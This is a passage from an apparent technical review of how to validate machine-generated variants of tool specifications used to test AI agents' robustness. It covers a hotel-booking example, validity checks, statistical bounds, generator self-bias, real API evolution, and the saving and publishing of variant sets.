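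The 11 entries show that changes like those in the test happen, but they can't show how often. The paper does not explain how the entries were chosen, and both companies are software firms with unusually detailed public changelogs. Notion alone published more than 35 entries between 7 October and 11 November 2026. Even if the 11 were a random sample, the nine that resembled the operators would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 48% to 98%.

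## How to check that a generated variant is valid

An agent's score drops in the same way whether a faulty scorer rejects a correct call or a faulty variant leaves the agent with no correct call to make. The studies described so far used replay, model judges or human reviewers to check for faulty variants, but each method misses faults that another would catch. A tester can combine them, starting with the one that takes the least work, so that the most laborious checks are needed only for variants that have passed the others.

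| Check | Faults it finds | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and legal names | Broken JSON, forbidden characters, overlong names | Two tools with the same name |
| Collisions | Duplicate names in the tool list | Different names that suggest the same job |
| Mapping of fields and values | Missing parameters, missing options, changed types | Wrong conversions |
| Translation there and back | Rounding, unit and date errors in calls | Errors in responses |
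| Replay of a reference solution | Adapter errors that change the outcome | Misleading text |
| Model's judgement | Descriptions that contradict the code | Some type errors and vague wording |
| Human review | Ambiguity, unusual use of terms | Faults outside the sample |

### A hotel tool with several faults

Suppose a hotel's booking system has an invented tool called `hold_room`, and a language model rewrites it:

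```
Original
name:         hold_room
description:  Hold a room free of charge. The hold expires after
              the given number of hours.
parameters:   room_id     (text)          from search_rooms
              hours       (whole number)  1 to 72
              rate        "standard", "member" or "corporate"
```

Variant
name:         secure@room
description:  Confirm the guest's booking for a room.
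parameters:   room_code   (text)          from search_rooms
              days        (whole number)  1 to 3
              price_plan  "public" or "member"
```

The hotel also has a tool called `book_room`, which books a room and charges the guest's card.

### Names and fields

A program can check names and fields in a fraction of a second without calling the back end. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the @ sign in names, so the tester changes a name that contains it to `secure_room`. A legal specification may still be unusable if it relies on schema features that the software reading it doesn't support. Liu and colleagues avoided `oneOf`, a keyword that offers a choice between several layouts, because tool-call parsers don't handle it reliably.

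Next, the program checks the whole list for duplicate names. The generator rewrote each tool in a separate prompt, as GPT-5-mini did for Zhou and colleagues, and it also renamed `book_room` to `secure_room`. Two tools now share that name, so a call to it could mean either one. The tester removes the duplicate by renaming the booking tool `reserve_room`.

To check the fields, the program needs a record that pairs every old parameter and permitted value with exactly one new one. The hotel variant has no counterpart for `corporate`, so an agent could not complete any task that needs the corporate rate. The tester adds a third option, `company`. If a variant splits or merges parameters, the record has to give a rule for converting them. The record should also cover responses. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* lists seven reported issues with mismatched data formats, including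 wrong field names and unsupported types.

A program can also check a little of the prose. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash reword the users' requests, then used a program to measure how many values from the reference solution could still be recovered from the new text. They kept the original wording for 49 of the 2,748 requests because too many values were missing from the reworded versions. A tester could require each number and unit in an old description to appear in the new one. This would catch a lost limit, but not the change from "hold" to "confirm".

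### Running calls through the adapter

A round-trip test converts an original call into the variant's form, passes it through the adapter and compares the result with the original. Because `days` must be a whole number, a hold of 36 hours (1.5 days) becomes 2 days. The adapter turns this into 48 hours, and the comparison fails. Holds of 24, 48 and 72 hours would pass, so the test calls should include values that may not convert exactly, as well as those in the answer key.

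The tester might repair this by allowing fractions of a day. The 36-hour hold would then pass, but an agent could write `days=0.3`, which is 7.2 hours, and the back end accepts only whole hours. To find this fault, the program also has to generate calls that the variant's schema permits and confirm that the back end accepts them. Keeping the parameter in whole hours solves both problems. Because a repair can introduce a new fault, the repaired variant should go through all the earlier checks again.

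Replay runs a complete task with the original tools and again with the variant, each time starting from an identical copy of the hotel's database. Suppose the adapter shortens room "A-204" to "204" in the search results. An agent would pass "204" to the next tool, and the back end would not recognise it. Replay finds this fault only if it takes the room code from the search response, because a call with "A-204" copied from the stored solution would succeed.

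When the program compares the final databases, it must ignore booking numbers, because two correct runs may create different ones. It must still compare expiry times, or it would miss a hold of the wrong length.

*VerifierBench* (2026) offers a way to test the checking program itself. Its test cases include reference solutions, other correct solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the checker. Each case is labelled pass or fail before any checker runs. In the hotel example, a tester could confirm that the checker accepts a solution that searches twice before holding the right room and rejects one that holds the wrong room.

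The hotel variant now passes replay, although its description still says that it confirms a booking. Replay cannot detect the error because the reference solution already contains the right call, and the adapter and back end never read the description. An agent has to choose its call from the description, so it might place a temporary hold for a guest who wanted a firm booking. The false description of `read_text_file` that Xu and colleagues tested would pass replay for the same reason.

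### What a model can judge

A model judge can compare the new description with what the tool does if it has the tool's code. If it has only the old and new descriptions, it may approve a faithful paraphrase of a description that was already wrong.

The judge's accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. Shi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the description and code of each real tool they studied, and tested three ways of asking on 400 human-labelled pairs.

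| Question | Mismatches found (of 197) | Sound pairs wrongly flagged (of 203) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description consistent with the code? | 93 | 4 |
| Is the description inconsistent with the code? | 197 | 53 |
| Both, with a further prompt if the answers differ | 192 | 8 |

A tester who asked only whether the text was consistent would have missed more than half of the mismatches. Asking whether it was inconsistent found them all but also raised many false alarms. At the same error rates, in a batch of 1,000 variants with 50 faulty ones, that second question would produce about 248 false alarms and the combined method about 37.

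The combined method probably misses more mismatches than the table suggests. The researchers drew half of the 400 pairs from those it had flagged and half from those it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. People found mismatches in 5 of the 200 passed pairs. If that rate holds for all 15,123 passed pairs, the method missed about 378 mismatches and correctly flagged about 1,831, so it found about 83% of all mismatches. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five missed mismatches.

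Shi and colleagues also created faulty descriptions of known kinds, 40 of each. The combined method caught all 40 that overstated what the code does, but only 26 of the 40 vague ones. It would therefore probably catch "Confirm the guest's booking", which is an overstatement. The tester changes it to "Hold a room free of charge for the given number of hours."

Model judges are less dependable at checking types. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2026) generated training examples for tool-using models and used Qwen-Max to check whether the requests and calls made sense. Qwen-Max agreed with human judgments on 94 of 100 randomly sampled items. In some of the disagreements, it had accepted a fractional value where the schema required an integer, or the name of a geographic location where a tool expected a city.

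A judge can easily make the first mistake because a 7.2-hour hold makes sense in English. Whether the back end accepts it depends on the field's type in the schema, which a program can check with certainty. The second mistake is harder for a program to catch because a city and a region are both valid text.

Zeng and colleagues call the 94% agreement a "sanity check". With 100 items, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 98%. Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many faults a judge catches. If 95 of the 100 items had been sound, a judge that accepted everything would have scored 95%.

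ToolLoop combines the judge with fixed rules and a syntax parser. If an example fails, the generator gets a list of the faults and up to three more attempts. The two kinds of check largely found different faults. Of the 280 examples that still failed after those attempts, 192 failed only the judge's check, 83 failed only the rules, and 5 failed both. These were training examples rather than rewritten specifications, but using both kinds of check should also work for variants.

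Telling the generator what was wrong so it can repair a failed example also seems better than discarding the example. A small model trained on the repaired examples scored 86.4% on BFCL, compared with 82.6% when the researchers discarded the failed examples. They suggest that discarding tends to remove difficult examples, so the variants left in a robustness test might also be unusually easy.

A model that judges variants it wrote may repeat its own misunderstanding, so it seems safer to have a different model judge them. AgentPerturb, for example, applied its four checks using a model that had not written any of the edits.

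### What people should review

The descriptions in the hotel variant are now accurate, but a person who read the whole tool list might still reject it. If a guest says, "Reserve me a room, but don't charge me yet," the agent should call `secure_room`, because `reserve_room` charges the guest's card. The new names make it easy to choose the wrong tool here, which the old names, `hold_room` and `book_room`, did not. A careful model judge might also flag this if it received the whole list.

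Putting a clear alias next to each altered name is a quick test that can show whether the names are causing failures. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) used it in *ToolRobustBench*, a benchmark that makes 14 kinds of change to tool specifications, users' requests, returned data and error reports. On 30 tasks with altered names and descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 21 without the aliases and on all 30 with them. People would still have to decide whether the altered names were misleading or only unfamiliar.

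Human reviewers can check whether the scorer judged the agent's answer correctly and, separately, whether the agent had a fair chance of answering. The main audit of ToolRobustBench covered the first. Trained annotators examined 140 records, ten for each kind of change, without seeing the scorer's labels. The researchers excluded unclear judgements, which left 86 records to compare. The annotators agreed with the scorer about task success in 89.5% of these. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.78.

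This result does not show that the test items were valid, because a human and a scorer can agree that the agent failed an impossible item. The annotators also judged whether each item was properly constructed, but the published agreement table covers only scoring labels.

Zheng and colleagues examined validity separately for their hardest kind of change, which removes information from a tool's response. A human annotator judged, for each of 60 altered responses, whether the original answer could still be recovered. The last column shows the number of items in a larger set that at least one of the seven tested models solved.

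| Strength of the change | Fully or partly recoverable by a person | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

The researchers conclude that impossible items do not explain the failures in general, because the annotator could recover at least part of the answer in 41 of the 60 cases. That conclusion is reasonable for the light changes, which left every answer at least partly recoverable. But 13 of the 20 heavy responses contained too little information to recover any of the answer. Failures on those items are weak evidence about the models, unless the user's request supplied the missing information. The annotator judged only the response, but the models also saw the request.

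Based on the last column, a further check is to run several strong agents on each variant. If any agent succeeds, that is good evidence that the task is solvable, but it may still be solvable if they all fail. After the light changes, all 20 sampled answers were still at least partly recoverable, yet the models together solved only 23 of 48 items with these changes. A tester should not discard every variant that the agent under test fails, because that would hide the weaknesses the test is meant to find.

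### How invalid variants exaggerate a drop

Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the answer changes. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used this method on small language models trained to classify film reviews, news stories and software issues. Their results show how much invalid variants can matter, although they did not test tool agents.

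In one test, a program deleted the most influential word from each film review. This changed the classification by DistilBERT, one of the models tested, in 17.57% of cases. The new classification might have been correct if the deleted word carried the reviewer's opinion. After a filter removed variants that were unnatural or had a different meaning, the figure fell to 1.71%, so about nine-tenths of the apparent failures disappeared.

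Fewer failures disappeared when a language model rewrote the reviews instead. DistilBERT's failure rate fell from 7.10% to 2.54% on reviews, but only from 11.08% to 8.48% on software issues. The share of invalid variants probably depends on both the generator and the task, so a tester can't safely assume that a rate from another study applies to their own variants.

The filter made mistakes in both directions. People judged that the correct answer was unchanged in 179 of the 189 variants that passed its check of meaning, but also in 66 of the 108 that it rejected. Some of the failures that disappeared were therefore probably genuine. One example in the paper met the filter's limits despite adding a plainly negative opinion: "It provides a fresh perspective" became "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective."

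For a tool agent, the effect of invalid variants is easy to calculate if every invalid variant makes its task unsolvable. Let *q* be the share of such variants and *s* the agent's score on the valid ones. The agent scores zero on the unsolvable tasks, so

measured score = (1 − q) × s.

Suppose an agent scores 0.80 with the original specifications and 0.76 with valid variants, but 5% of the variants are unsolvable. Its measured score across all variants is 0.95 × 0.76 = 0.722. The measured drop is 7.8 points instead of the true 4, so nearly half of it comes from the unsolvable variants.

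Unsolvable variants add a drop of *q* × *s* to an agent's score, where *q* is the share of variants that are unsolvable and *s* is the agent's score on valid ones. The added drop is therefore larger for stronger agents. If 5% of variants are unsolvable, an agent that scores 0.95 on valid variants loses 4.75 percentage points, while one that scores 0.30 loses 1.5. Unsolvable variants can therefore make a strong agent look more fragile than a weak one even if valid variants affect both equally.

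Some invalid variants raise the score instead. If a new description reveals an answer that the agent was supposed to look up, the agent might solve a task it would otherwise have failed. In that case the formula does not apply, and the measured drop could be too small.

### How many variants to review

Suppose a reviewer examines 50 randomly chosen variants, finds no invalid ones and makes no mistakes. If a share *q* of a large collection is invalid, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that probability falls to 5%:

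(1 − q)^50 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 50, up to about 5.8% of the variants could therefore still be invalid. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge samples of about this size. The reviewer would have to find no faults in 149 variants to lower the upper bound to 2%, and none in 299 to lower it to 1%.

Reviewers miss some invalid variants, which raises the upper bound on the share that are invalid. If a reviewer notices only 80% of invalid variants, finding none in a sample of 50 leaves an upper bound of about 7.3%.

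The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently. If 100 tasks use the same rewritten specification, one bad sentence in it can spoil many of them. Reviewing 50 of those tasks means reviewing the same variant 50 times, so the sample should consist of specifications rather than tasks. A person can read every specification in a toolkit as small as ToolQA-D's, which has eleven altered tools.

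The upper bound also shows how uncertain a measured drop is. In the example above, the agent scored 0.80 on the originals and 0.722 on the variants. If the tester knows only that between 0% and 5.8% of the variants are unsolvable, the score on valid variants could be between 0.722 and about 0.767. The true drop would then be between 3.3 and 7.8 points, before allowing for chance variation in the agent's results.

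## What generated variants can distort or leave out

Even if every variant passes those checks, the measured drop in agent performance can mislead. It depends on which model wrote the variants, which changes that model produced, how many sets it wrote, and which sets the tester kept.

### When the generator is also under test

A specification may be easier for a model to use if the model generated the wording. When Lee and colleagues gave tools the names that Llama-3.1-8B was most likely to generate, the model's accuracy in choosing tools rose by about ten points. In a robustness test, the same effect would make the model that generated the variants look less fragile than the other models tested.

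In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write and grade a translation test that all three then took. On average, each model ranked itself first on its own test. The bias almost vanished when the texts were in English and a separate metric graded the translations. Writing the test then shifted a model's own rank by at most 0.08, in no consistent direction. These conditions are similar to those of a tool test, which usually has an English specification and a program as its grader. With languages the models write less well, such as Bemba, the shift was 0.09 to 0.24 in favour of the model that wrote the test. The researchers think that models write varied English but repeat a few phrases in Bemba. Tool names are in English, but they are short and formulaic, so the result for English texts may not fully apply to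 them.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that wording contributed little to the advantage models have on questions they generate themselves. The study tested seven models and divided each model's score by the average score of the seven. This ratio was higher on a model's own questions than on a human-made benchmark, by an average of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. When the models only paraphrased human questions, the gains were just 0.021 and 0.006. Wrong answer keys accounted for most of the bias, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. A robustness test normally keeps the original benchmark's answers, so it should avoid this source of bias.

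Two of the benchmarks described earlier tested a model on variants it had written. GPT-4 wrote the altered names in ToolQA-D, but Chen and colleagues report that its score still fell from 57.7 to 40.3 on the held-out variants. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote none of the names, fell less. Writing the names may have made GPT-4's drop smaller, but nobody measured how far its score would have fallen with another model's names. Any advantage would have been limited, because the error messages gave each new name.

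In AgentPerturb, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the changes and apparently wrote them. Xu and colleagues report that it lost only 4.4% of its score on APEX-Agents, far less than average, but 24.7% on Toolathlon, close to the average. Its small loss on APEX-Agents could reflect an advantage in handling changes it wrote itself, but Kimi-K3 wrote none of them and lost even less there, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the same developer, lost more than any other model. Also, most of the edits didn't concern tools.

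A third benchmark, *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 to update the code of 123 Model Context Protocol servers over five rounds. A model judge scored agents on 201 tasks before and after the updates. The researchers also tested three agents on 86 tasks with 50 real versions from the servers' histories, which is closer to a control than anything in the first two benchmarks.

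| Agent | Relative drop, generated versions | Relative drop, real versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the generator's successor, lost the least on both the generated and the real versions. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was 8.4 points in one test and 8.2 in the other, so its similarity to the generator probably explains little of that lead. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks.

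### A crossed experiment

To measure the author's advantage properly, a tester would have several models each write a full set of variants from the same prompt, put all the sets through the same validity checks, and have every model attempt the same tasks with every set. Suppose two models, A and B, show these drops in points:

| Model tested | A's variants | B's variants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 |
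| B | 9 | 13 |

Model A loses less on its own variants than on B's, which looks like an author's advantage. But B also does better with A's variants. B's variants are simply harder by 4 points, and B is the less robust model by 5. The advantage is what remains after allowing for both:

advantage = [(A on B's + B on A's) − (A on A's + B on B's)] / 2 = [(8 + 9) − (4 + 13)] / 2 = 0

If each model had lost 2 points less on its own variants, the formula would give 2.

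The experiment should also include a set of variants written by people, like PIPE's synonyms. If all the models share habits, they may all handle one another's variants easily, and a comparison among models alone would not reveal this.

With four generators, four subjects, three sets from each generator and 200 tasks, the experiment takes 9,600 runs on the variants and 800 on the originals. A precaution that takes fewer runs is to use a generator from a developer whose models are not under test. Another is to mix several generators. Yuan and colleagues did this, and also had the models paraphrase one another's questions and correct one another's answers. The average correlation of their results with human-made benchmarks then rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues caution that a model may add its own bias when it paraphrases another's text.

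### How real interfaces change

Language models can generate predictable changes. For example, GPT-4 renamed `DBName` to `DatabaseName` in both ToolQA-D sets, although the second was meant to test unfamiliar changes. Developers also make many kinds of API changes besides renaming.

Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, compared successive versions of 3,075 web APIs and found 506,273 changes of 195 types. These were the most frequent among the changes that they could classify as either breaking or harmless to existing programs:

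| Change | Occurrences | APIs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Path (the address of a function) added | 37,928 | 2,182 |
| Optional response field removed | 34,172 | 826 |
| Response field's type changed | 23,048 | 714 |
| Permitted value removed from a response field | 21,210 | 319 |
| Optional request field added | 19,814 | 1,019 |
| Response field became required | 18,112 | 507 |
| Path removed without deprecation | 15,877 | 1,211 |

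Four of the seven affect responses, which most of the tests described above either leave unchanged or only wrap in a new object. The table can't show how common renaming is, because a program that compares two files would probably record a rename as a removal and an addition.

Tools for agents change in similar ways. Liu, Hu and colleagues examined 9,273 versions of 515 Model Context Protocol servers. The most common changes were edits to tool descriptions, new tools, edits to parameter descriptions and new optional parameters. By the latest version, developers had modified or removed 54.6% of a server's original tools. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) studied 604 releases of 39 servers and found 907 new tools and 1,197 changes to the inputs of existing ones. Every old call remained valid after 580 of the input changes.

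Descriptions also grew longer over the servers' histories, so many of the edits probably added information. A test that only paraphrases descriptions doesn't cover such additions. In one of MCPEvol-Bench's generated updates, the description of a train-ticket tool gained a note that another tool could look up station codes. Before the update, the agent searched by city and found all the trains. Afterward, it looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed trains, and its score fell from 10 to 5.

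Some changes never appear in a specification. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, describes web APIs that change the content or meaning of their responses without changing the form of the call. The weather tool that switched to Fahrenheit is an example.

*Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) cites a 2013 finding that more than 80% of changes to web services were refactorings, which reorganise software without changing what it does. Meaning-preserving variants imitate these changes well. But 12 of the 17 practitioners interviewed for the 2023 study said they made breaking changes to introduce new functions.

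Researchers have not yet agreed on a mixture of changes for a generator to copy. In a doctoral thesis, Serbout (2025) found breaking changes 2.44 times as often as non-breaking ones. Serbout and Pautasso had earlier counted fewer breaking changes (151,329) than non-breaking ones (181,916), plus 173,028 that could be either.

### Why the average does not predict failures after real updates

The average drop after real updates depends on how common each kind of change is:

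expected drop = sum over all kinds of (share of real updates × drop for that kind)

MCPEvol-Bench shows how much the mix of changes can affect the average drop in score. Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 on a 10-point scale, while removing a parameter raised it by 0.08. If a test contained equal numbers of these two changes, the average drop would be 0.44. If nine in ten real updates added a tool and the rest removed a parameter, it would be 0.86. These estimates are rough because many servers underwent several changes, and the researchers divided the combined effect equally among them. Calculating the average drop for real updates also requires an estimate for every kind of change, including those that no generator has produced.

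The similar drops for generated and real versions in the table above don't solve this problem. The real versions were apparently older than the servers for which the researchers had written and screened the tasks. An older server may lack a tool that a task needs, so the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to an update.

Generated changes can be harder to detect than real ones. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, studied changes that make an agent's written instructions out of date. They used 174 changes proposed by Qwen3.6-Plus and 107 from public software registries and changelogs. A pattern-matching program detected 78% of the real changes but only 33% of the generated ones. The generated set covered eight types of change and the real set five, which may explain part of the gap.

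It seems best to report the drop for each kind of change separately, so that readers can weight it by how common that change is in their own tools. A tester can also use real pairs of old and new specifications. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out that the official registry of Model Context Protocol servers doesn't keep old tool definitions, so the tester has to install old releases and request the list of tools from each one. Ameur and colleagues got a response from 604 of the 657 releases they tried. Completing tasks with old servers is harder, since many depend on services that have changed or disappeared. For simple changes, an adapter can connect the old specification to a back end that still works.

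### Saving the variants and writing more than one set

If a tester runs the same prompt twice, the generator will usually produce different variants. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next token every time, reduces the variation, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that the output of hosted models can still vary at that setting. The provider may also update or withdraw the generator, and then nobody can recreate the variants from the prompt and random seed.

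The tester should therefore save the variants and their adapters, along with the prompt, model version, settings and seed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues saved the prompts, altered schemas and validation results for every run. Storage costs almost nothing, so rejected candidates are worth saving too. Fan and colleagues kept only 174 of 422 proposed changes, and rejection on that scale could remove most of the examples of one kind of change.

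Saving one set makes a result repeatable, but doesn't show how much it depends on that set. In ToolQA-D, for example, Llama3-8B lost far more with one of GPT-4's two toolkits than with the other. A tester can estimate the uncertainty with this formula:

(standard error)² = v²/m + t²/N

Here *m* is the number of independently written sets, and *v* is the standard deviation of the true drop from one set to another. *N* is the total number of tasks compared before and after the change, and *t* is the standard deviation of the result from task to task within a set. Suppose *v* is 5 points and *t* is 45, which is about right if a fifth of the tasks switch between pass and fail. With 1,000 tasks and one set, the standard error is 5.2 points. With ten sets of 100 tasks each, it is 2.1. Both designs use the same number of runs, but with one set the standard error cannot fall below 5 points, however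 many tasks the tester adds.

Tasks that share a variant are not independent evidence, because an agent that misunderstands one new name may fail every task that needs that tool. All 700 easy questions in ToolQA-D use the same altered toolkits, so a margin of error that treats them as 700 separate tests will be too small.

Ameur and colleagues faced the same problem with real changes. Of the 580 changes that kept old calls valid, their labelling program flagged 84, or 14.5%, as giving the agent new power over matters such as where data goes. If the 580 were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 12% to 17%. But two servers accounted for 62 of the 84, and resampling whole servers widened the interval to 3.5–25.2%. A tester with several sets of variants can resample whole sets in the same way. The main extra work is checking each additional set for validity.

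### Choosing and publishing variants

A tester who keeps only the variants that cause failures will exaggerate how fragile an agent is, partly because some of those failures happen by chance. Suppose ten sets of variants are all harmless, and the tester tries each set on 100 different tasks. With the same *t* of 45, chance alone gives each measured drop a standard deviation of 4.5 points. On average, the worst of the ten sets will show a drop of about 7 points, although the true drop is zero.

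Searching for damaging variants is still a good way to find weaknesses. To learn how serious a weakness is, the tester should run the chosen variants again on new tasks and report how many candidates the search tried. Estimating how often agents fail requires a random sample of all the valid variants, chosen by a rule set before any agent runs. Ameur and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of their research plan before they collected their data, but they didn't deposit it with an outside body, so readers have to trust them about the timing.

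Publishing the variants lets others check the work, but the variants may then enter the training data of later models. Yuan and colleagues found that some models did relatively better on human-made benchmarks than on generated ones, and traced this to the human-made questions having been in their training data. In a robustness test, such contamination can make the measured drop larger or smaller. Suppose an agent that had seen neither set of tasks would score 70 on the original tools and 66 on the variants, a drop of 4. If it has memorised the original tasks and scores 80 on them, the drop becomes 14. If a later version still scores 80 on the originals but has also seen the variants and scores 78 on those, the drop is only 2, though it may be no better at reading new specifications. Liu, Tan and colleagues found that training on altered specifications helped little with unfamiliar kinds of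 change.

A tester can publish the method and a few examples, keep the other variants private, and release them once a new set has replaced them. Until then, outsiders can't check the private variants for errors. Scores on the new set won't be directly comparable with the old ones, so the tester has to run a few unchanged agents on both sets to see whether the new set is harder. Models with downloadable weights suit these comparison runs because no provider can update or withdraw the tester's copy.
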